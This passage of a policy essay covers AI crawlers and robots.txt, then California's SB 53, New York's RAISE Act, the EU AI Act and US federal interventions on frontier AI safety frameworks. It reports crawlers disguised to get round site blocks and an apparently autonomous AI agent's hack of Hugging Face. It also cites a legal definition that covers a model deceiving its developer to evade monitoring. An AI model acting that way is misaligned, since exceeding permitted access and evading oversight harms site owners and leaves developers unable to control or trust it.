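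The rate could also have risen without crawlers becoming less likely to obey robots.txt. If a program ignores the file and requests 1,000 pages, 30 of which owners have excluded, TollBit will record a rate of 3 per cent. If owners later exclude 300 of those pages, the rate becomes 30 per cent, although the program behaves as before. New exclusions probably explain only part of the real increase, since most of TollBit's publishers had already excluded the best-known crawlers before 2025. The mix of traffic also changed. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, visits to collect training data fell by about 15 per cent, while live fetching for chatbots rose by about 33 per cent.

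The newest figures cover the first half of 2026 and use a different measure, so they don't show whether compliance improved. About 15 per cent of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached excluded pages, PPC Land reports. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's crawler each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had excluded them by name. Only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in the whole analysis were European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*.

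### Blocks and lawsuits

Many site owners no longer rely on asking crawlers to stay away. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than 20 per cent of web domains, can block a crawler before it reaches a site. Since 15 September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements on sites new to its network. It also planned to block crawlers that combine search with training, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft, wherever a customer had chosen to block training. On the day the default took effect, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a shared approach with those three companies that lets sites stay in search results while refusing AI training.

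The timing suggests that the prospect of losing access to so many sites helped produce the agreement. A single site that blocks a crawler excludes it only from that site's pages. Cloudflare is closer to a party that can compel compliance, though its customers can change the settings. The company described the loss of trusted status on its network as "a deterrent with teeth", which robots.txt lacks.

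Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who excluded AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Some AI companies can also get around blocks by using outside services whose programs look like ordinary browsers and solve the puzzles meant to stop bots. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to reach sites that had excluded it, which Perplexity disputed. If blocking mainly catches crawlers that identify themselves truthfully, it could encourage operators to disguise them, much as the biological weapons ban led the Soviet Union to conceal its programme.

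Courts have so far given robots.txt little force of its own. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, claiming that GPTBot had ignored its robots.txt rules and so broken an American law against getting round technical locks on copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign (Barry Sookman's blog, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025). The decision left other parts of the lawsuit standing, and copying a page may still infringe copyright whether or not the site uses robots.txt.

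Other cases concern whether a program has to identify itself. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a retailer won a temporary order against an AI shopping agent in a dispute over the developer's choice not to identify the agent to the site, but a federal appeals court lifted the order in August 2026. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from the site. Anthropic rejected the claims. The allegation is a reason not to treat ClaudeBot's perfect score at Duke as proof of how it behaves everywhere.

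The Duke experiment is nevertheless good evidence that an unenforced request changed what some AI crawlers did, since their behaviour changed when robots.txt did. Habit and reputation probably explain most of that, because the companies had made public promises that anyone with a server could check. The norm weakened where obeying it would have left a chatbot unable to answer its user's question. Anthropic's promise for its own page fetcher has been easier to keep so far, because only 9 per cent of European sites and 26 per cent of North American ones in TollBit's data exclude it. If more sites exclude it, Claude will fail to open more of the pages its users ask for, while rivals that claim the exception can still fetch them.

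## Penalties arriving behind voluntary practice: California, Brussels and Washington

Safety frameworks had no legal force at first, but they have since acquired some. In January 2026 California gained the power to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and in August the European Union gained the power to impose much larger fines. Developers could see these laws coming, which makes it harder to tell how voluntary their earlier promises were.

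### Promises made in the shadow of a law

Political scientists call this situation the shadow of hierarchy. Governments often rely on companies to help make policy in technical fields because the companies know more. Heritier and Eckert (2008) used the concept to study self-regulation by European industry in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. On this account, an industry will restrain itself if it believes the government will otherwise legislate. The threat has to be credible, but the government need not carry it out.

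Suppose a law would cost an industry *L*. Lawmakers will pass it with probability *p* if the industry does nothing, and with a lower probability *r* if it regulates itself. Self-regulation at a cost of *c* then pays when

*c* ≤ (*p* − *r*)*L*.

If the law would cost the industry 100 and self-regulation cuts its probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the industry should be willing to spend up to 30 on self-regulation. It should spend nothing if the law has no chance of passing or will pass regardless. An industry that wants the law, perhaps because it would bind careless rivals, has no reason to prevent it. Even when self-regulation is worth the cost to the industry as a whole, each company would prefer the others to pay.

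Credible threats of legislation don't always work. Meyer describes how the European Commission tried to get self-regulation from the intermodal transport industry, which moves containers between ships, trains and lorries. The industry took the threat seriously, and public bodies had a good deal of control over the private talks, but the threat did not have the effect the theory predicts. A threat may give companies a reason to agree without settling which of them should bear the cost.

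The threat of American regulation grew and then receded. When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks in 2023, senators were discussing licences for AI models and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict Californian bill, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. If companies had been publishing frameworks mainly because they feared American law, they should then have lost interest, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025. European rules were still on the way, so this isn't a clean test, but the Seoul deadline was probably part of the reason.

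### California's fine for breaking your own rules

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

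The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore lets a company lower its standards openly but penalises it for ignoring a strict rule that it still publishes.

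Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt, which would matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it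 and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. If we again guess that a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 2 per cent, delaying it for half a day would cost more than the maximum fine for one violation. The Act has no rule for counting violations, and a court might find many in one release, but even a hundred maximum fines would come to less than a day's revenue.

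A fine of this size can't deter a company from an important release. If SB 53 does deter companies, it is mostly because the attorney general can investigate them, and because a judgment that a company broke its own safety rules could frighten its customers and investors. The state would then be using its power mainly to produce reliable information, and much of the deterrence would come from social sanctions.

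Lawmakers had considered stronger terms. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that late amendments to SB 53 itself reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from whistleblower protections and took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after lawmakers had amended it.

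The whistleblower rules may matter more than the fines. If employees who work on critical safety risks tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, the developer may not punish them for it. If such an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the rules do not cover disclosures to private evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that one of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October was its contact with METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, for the review of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 would not have protected the researcher just for talking to METR, though other Californian employment law might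 apply.

### Anthropic's two rulebooks

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. The company said the framework would satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, even where it exceeded or differed from the law.

The compliance framework covers hacking, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Hacking was not among the four kinds of capability in the February 2026 rewrite of the voluntary policy. Anthropic probably included it in the framework because SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks that a framework must address. The voluntary policy, however, contains more promises that could embarrass the company later, such as the roadmap it grades itself on, the conditions under which it would delay a model, and the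 outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

A careful lawyer would advise a company to keep its legally enforceable framework separate from its voluntary safety policy. California can fine a company for failing to follow its framework, so each additional promise in that document creates another way to break the law. OpenAI has kept its Frontier Governance Framework separate from its Preparedness Framework. Companies do seem to promise less in documents that carry legal force.

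It is less clear that legal force leads a company to promise less overall. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment from the voluntary document, and Holden Karnofsky attributed this to rivals and ambiguous tests, not fines. If SB 53 had allowed only one document, Anthropic might have written a cautious one, so keeping the two documents separate may have helped the fuller policy survive.

The separation may also fail in court. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description rather well. Even if a judge accepted Anthropic's choice of document, the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, including in a policy it calls voluntary.

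Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition grew. Its record since then is consistent with this. Two months later it dropped the pause, but publicly and with a promise of more reporting. SB 53 made the reporting compulsory but let the company decide whether to pause.

### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. It apparently caused none of the deaths, injuries or enormous losses that the definition requires. Wiener told Pho that California should have adopted the stricter bill.

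The attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), the same week that OpenAI signed the White House accord. On 16 November he sued, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) describes a similarly broad complaint about OpenAI's products.

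Bonta had said in September that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. That is a duty to prevent harm regardless of what a company has promised. If the courts accept it, OpenAI's framework could matter mainly as evidence of which dangers the company had foreseen. No developer appears to have paid a fine under SB 53 by early December 2026.

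OpenAI had by then urged California to tighten SB 53, in August (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had just begun paying for monitors on its training runs, and a stricter law could make its rivals pay for them too. It may also have expected new rules anyway and wanted to help write them. Either motive fits the inequality above, since a company in that position gains little by trying to block the law.

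### New York and the European Union

SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies ways to check them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first looked tougher than California's law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that cut these fines by 90% and brought the bill closer to California's.

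The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting these requirements. Companies that sign the Code get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must find another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

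The last row of the table assumes a company that earns $40 billion a year, which is OpenAI's third-quarter rate.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
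| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Largest fine as a share of revenue | 13 minutes' worth | 13 minutes' worth, then 39 | 11 days' worth, or $1.2 billion |

Only the European fine is large enough to offset the profit from an early release. The EU also defines incidents more broadly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act, though future attacks may not be. The attack came a few weeks before the Commission could impose fines. Developers can only guess how the Commission will use that power until it tries to collect a fine. But even if it punished only one serious breach in twenty, a $1.2 billion fine would mean an expected cost of $60 million per breach.

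Signing the Code is voluntary in a limited sense, since a large developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act or leave the European market. A company's compliance with the Code from now on is therefore little evidence that norms can bind without coercion.

### Voluntary access in Washington

For much of this period the federal government tried to prevent regulation. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order intended to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state laws on AI, according to the law firm DWT (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The administration began to intervene after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking.

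An executive order of 2 June set up a "voluntary framework" that let developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A classified process determines which models the framework covers. The order expressly ruled out a compulsory licence.

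Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, possibly because a public service can't easily check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company was doing it at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider release in July.

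Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He explains why in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to a licence, but the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A developer that has watched Anthropic lose its best products will treat a request as an instruction. Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never granted such a power and that the administration uses it in near-total secrecy.

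The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. Just Security pointed out that the administration had no authority to create a compulsory scheme without Congress or an existing statute, and predicted that the courts would quickly block one. That is probably right about a formal licence. But an informal request can still be hard to refuse, even without legal authority behind it, because a developer that refuses could lose months of sales before a judge rules.

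According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", but it complied. The power claim predicts this compliance, which also makes some of the evidence about norms harder to interpret. In August 2024, when refusing would have carried no obvious penalty, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their models before release. If they grant access now, outsiders cannot tell how much of that earlier willingness remains.

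Axios' *AI+ Government* has called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy". This differs from the shadow of hierarchy. A threat of legislation encourages good conduct only if companies know what conduct will satisfy the government. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the framework the administration reportedly finished in August was still unpublished in mid-October, and that the campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the export controls were part of the administration's feud with Anthropic over military use. If developers believe that, they will learn to stay on good terms with the White House, which would not necessarily make models safer.

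### Deception, negligence and certification

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook accepted an order to stop, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Duball cites reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other AI developers.

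Deception law is harder to apply to safety promises than to privacy promises. The FTC has to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care about its developer's threshold for biological weapons. Companies also face much less legal risk if they openly drop a promise for the future than if they secretly break it. Like SB 53, deception law therefore gives them an incentive to publicly revise a burdensome promise before they breach it.

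Private plaintiffs have used similar laws. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public statements about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The state's supreme court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. In 2004 California voters restricted these lawsuits to people who have lost money or property, so someone who has lost neither would struggle to sue over a broken AI safety promise.

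An accident victim would have a better case, because in a negligence suit a company's own policy can help show which dangers it knew about and what precautions it considered reasonable. SB 53 does not affect such claims. But the possibility that a policy will be used as evidence gives a company's lawyers another reason to keep it vague.

Proposals for an industry standards body aim to reverse that incentive by rewarding companies that accept precise rules. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence in some injury lawsuits. Finance has a stronger version, in which American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that can fine or expel them and whose rules a federal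 agency approves. Expulsion ends a broker's business, whereas an AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep training models. Like the nuclear industry's inspectors, a standards body for AI would probably need a regulator's backing to deal with a member that refused to comply.

SB 53 already links voluntary standards to penalties, though more weakly. A large developer's framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If developers agreed on a good standard and wrote it into their frameworks, California could fine them for ignoring it. The standards that the White House signatories have promised to work on could become enforceable this way, without a new law.

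### What the law took from the norms

Voluntary practice supplied much of the content of these laws. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Williams and Freund also describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for regulation. Guidance for developers now borrows from regulation too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the safety chapter of the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own survey of what companies had already promised.

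Legislators could hardly have written SB 53 so quickly if companies had not already tried such frameworks. The industry also could not easily call a requirement impossible when several companies already met it. That is an achievement for norms that nobody could enforce. But existing practice also partly limited what the law demanded. California required developers to publish frameworks but left out the audits in SB 1047, which most developers had not adopted. Legislators can most easily mandate what many companies already promise and do, which is often where a law is least needed.

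The laws have in turn helped to sustain some norms. xAI was late with its first framework but had the next one ready before SB 53 took effect. A large developer covered by SB 53 can no longer stop publishing a framework when it becomes inconvenient, as it could have in 2025. The commitments in a framework are less secure, since SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as a set of "speed limits". Legislators could cite published frameworks as a practice most developers already followed, but they have no such precedent for this bill because most of the companies that had promised to stop on their own have withdrawn or weakened the promise.
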